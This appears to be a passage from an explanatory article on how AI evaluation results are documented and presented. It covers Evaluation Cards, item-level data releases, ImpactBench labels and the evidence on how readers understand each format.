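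The site has two views of the same record. One, for researchers, lists the missing settings by name. The default view, meant for regulators and other non-specialists, gives the same information in a sentence such as "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented." It also describes what a benchmark measures, its main weakness and its intended use.

Collecting the results allowed Reuel and colleagues to audit them:

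| What they checked | Result |
|---|---|
| Results missing at least one setting needed to repeat the test | 96.5% |
| Documentation available for the median benchmark | 10.7% of the fields |
| Pairs of model and benchmark with results from only one party | 98.2% |
| Measures reported by several organisations, with scores more than 5% apart | 94 of 181 |

Where developers and outsiders had both published results for the same model and benchmark, outsiders reported 16.6% of the basic settings on average and developers reported none. Some settings may be missing because the software failed to extract them, though Reuel and colleagues attribute the gaps to the public record. The 5% limit also ignores chance. On a 30-question test, two more correct answers raise a score by 6.7 points.

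The cards give no grades or pass marks because Reuel and colleagues wanted to make gaps visible without enforcing a standard. This avoids the problem of who sets the grades, but an official with little time must still decide whether it matters that the prompting was not documented.

Researchers at Johns Hopkins and other institutions want evaluators to go further and publish every question with every answer. In *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026), they describe OpenEval, a collection of more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models. Anyone with such data could calculate tiers, pass rates or the share of questions a model gets right every time it tries. They could also notice sooner when a test no longer distinguishes between models. By 2023 a popular benchmark of toxic language could no longer separate versions of GPT, but it remained in wide use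 beyond 2024. Publishing questions makes it easier for them to leak into training data, a risk the researchers consider manageable.

*Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) proposes "nutrition labels" for AI, aimed at the general public. The researchers simulated 48,540 conversations between ten models and artificial teenage or adult users, and an AI judge scored the models' behaviour. The models did what experts considered beneficial in 68.7% of evaluations and avoided harm in only 53.1%. Most experts agreed with the judge in 83.3% of the cases they reviewed, so about one verdict in six is doubtful. The paper's listed checks cover the conversations and the scores, but not whether a parent would understand the label. The researchers' website also displays a ranking of the models.

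Real food labels have a better record. *A Meta-Analysis of Food Labeling Effects* (Shangguan et al., 2019) pooled 60 studies and found that labels reduced the energy people consumed by 6.6% and that manufacturers cut the artificial trans fat in their products by 64%. Much of the benefit may therefore reach shoppers who never read a label. But a laboratory can measure fat far more reliably than an AI judge can measure harm in a conversation.

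Schwartz and Waters would replace simulated users with real ones. They plan to have large panels of people use commercial AI systems for realistic tasks and describe how they adapted or abandoned them. They would then turn these accounts into regular indicators of usefulness and friction. These indicators would help buyers more directly than any benchmark, but Schwartz and Waters have not yet carried out the plan.

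### Which formats have had a test on readers

Most of the evidence about readers comes from the older cases. For AI results, there appears to be no published experiment that compares any of these formats with a plain ranking:

| Format | Evidence from readers of AI results | Evidence from other fields |
|---|---|---|
| Tiers and intervals | None | A randomised trial of ranked tables and funnel plots with health-care decision-makers |
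| Familiar units | Wide attention, and misreadings that METR has documented | Not needed for hours, which people already understand |
| Consistency scores | None | None found |
| Thresholds | None | Patients avoided hospitals flagged as worse than average, in one of two studies |
| Grades | None | Restaurant spending in Los Angeles, and choice experiments on energy labels |
| Records and labels | Favourable comments on Evaluation Cards from interviewees | 60 studies of food labels |

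The comments on Evaluation Cards came from people interviewed for its design, one of whom called the time it saved "huge". They had reason to favor a tool they had helped shape, and Reuel and colleagues plan more systematic testing of how people use it. The website can show the same record in two forms, so researchers could randomly assign officials to one of these views or to a ranking, then ask them whether a particular model needs extra safeguards.
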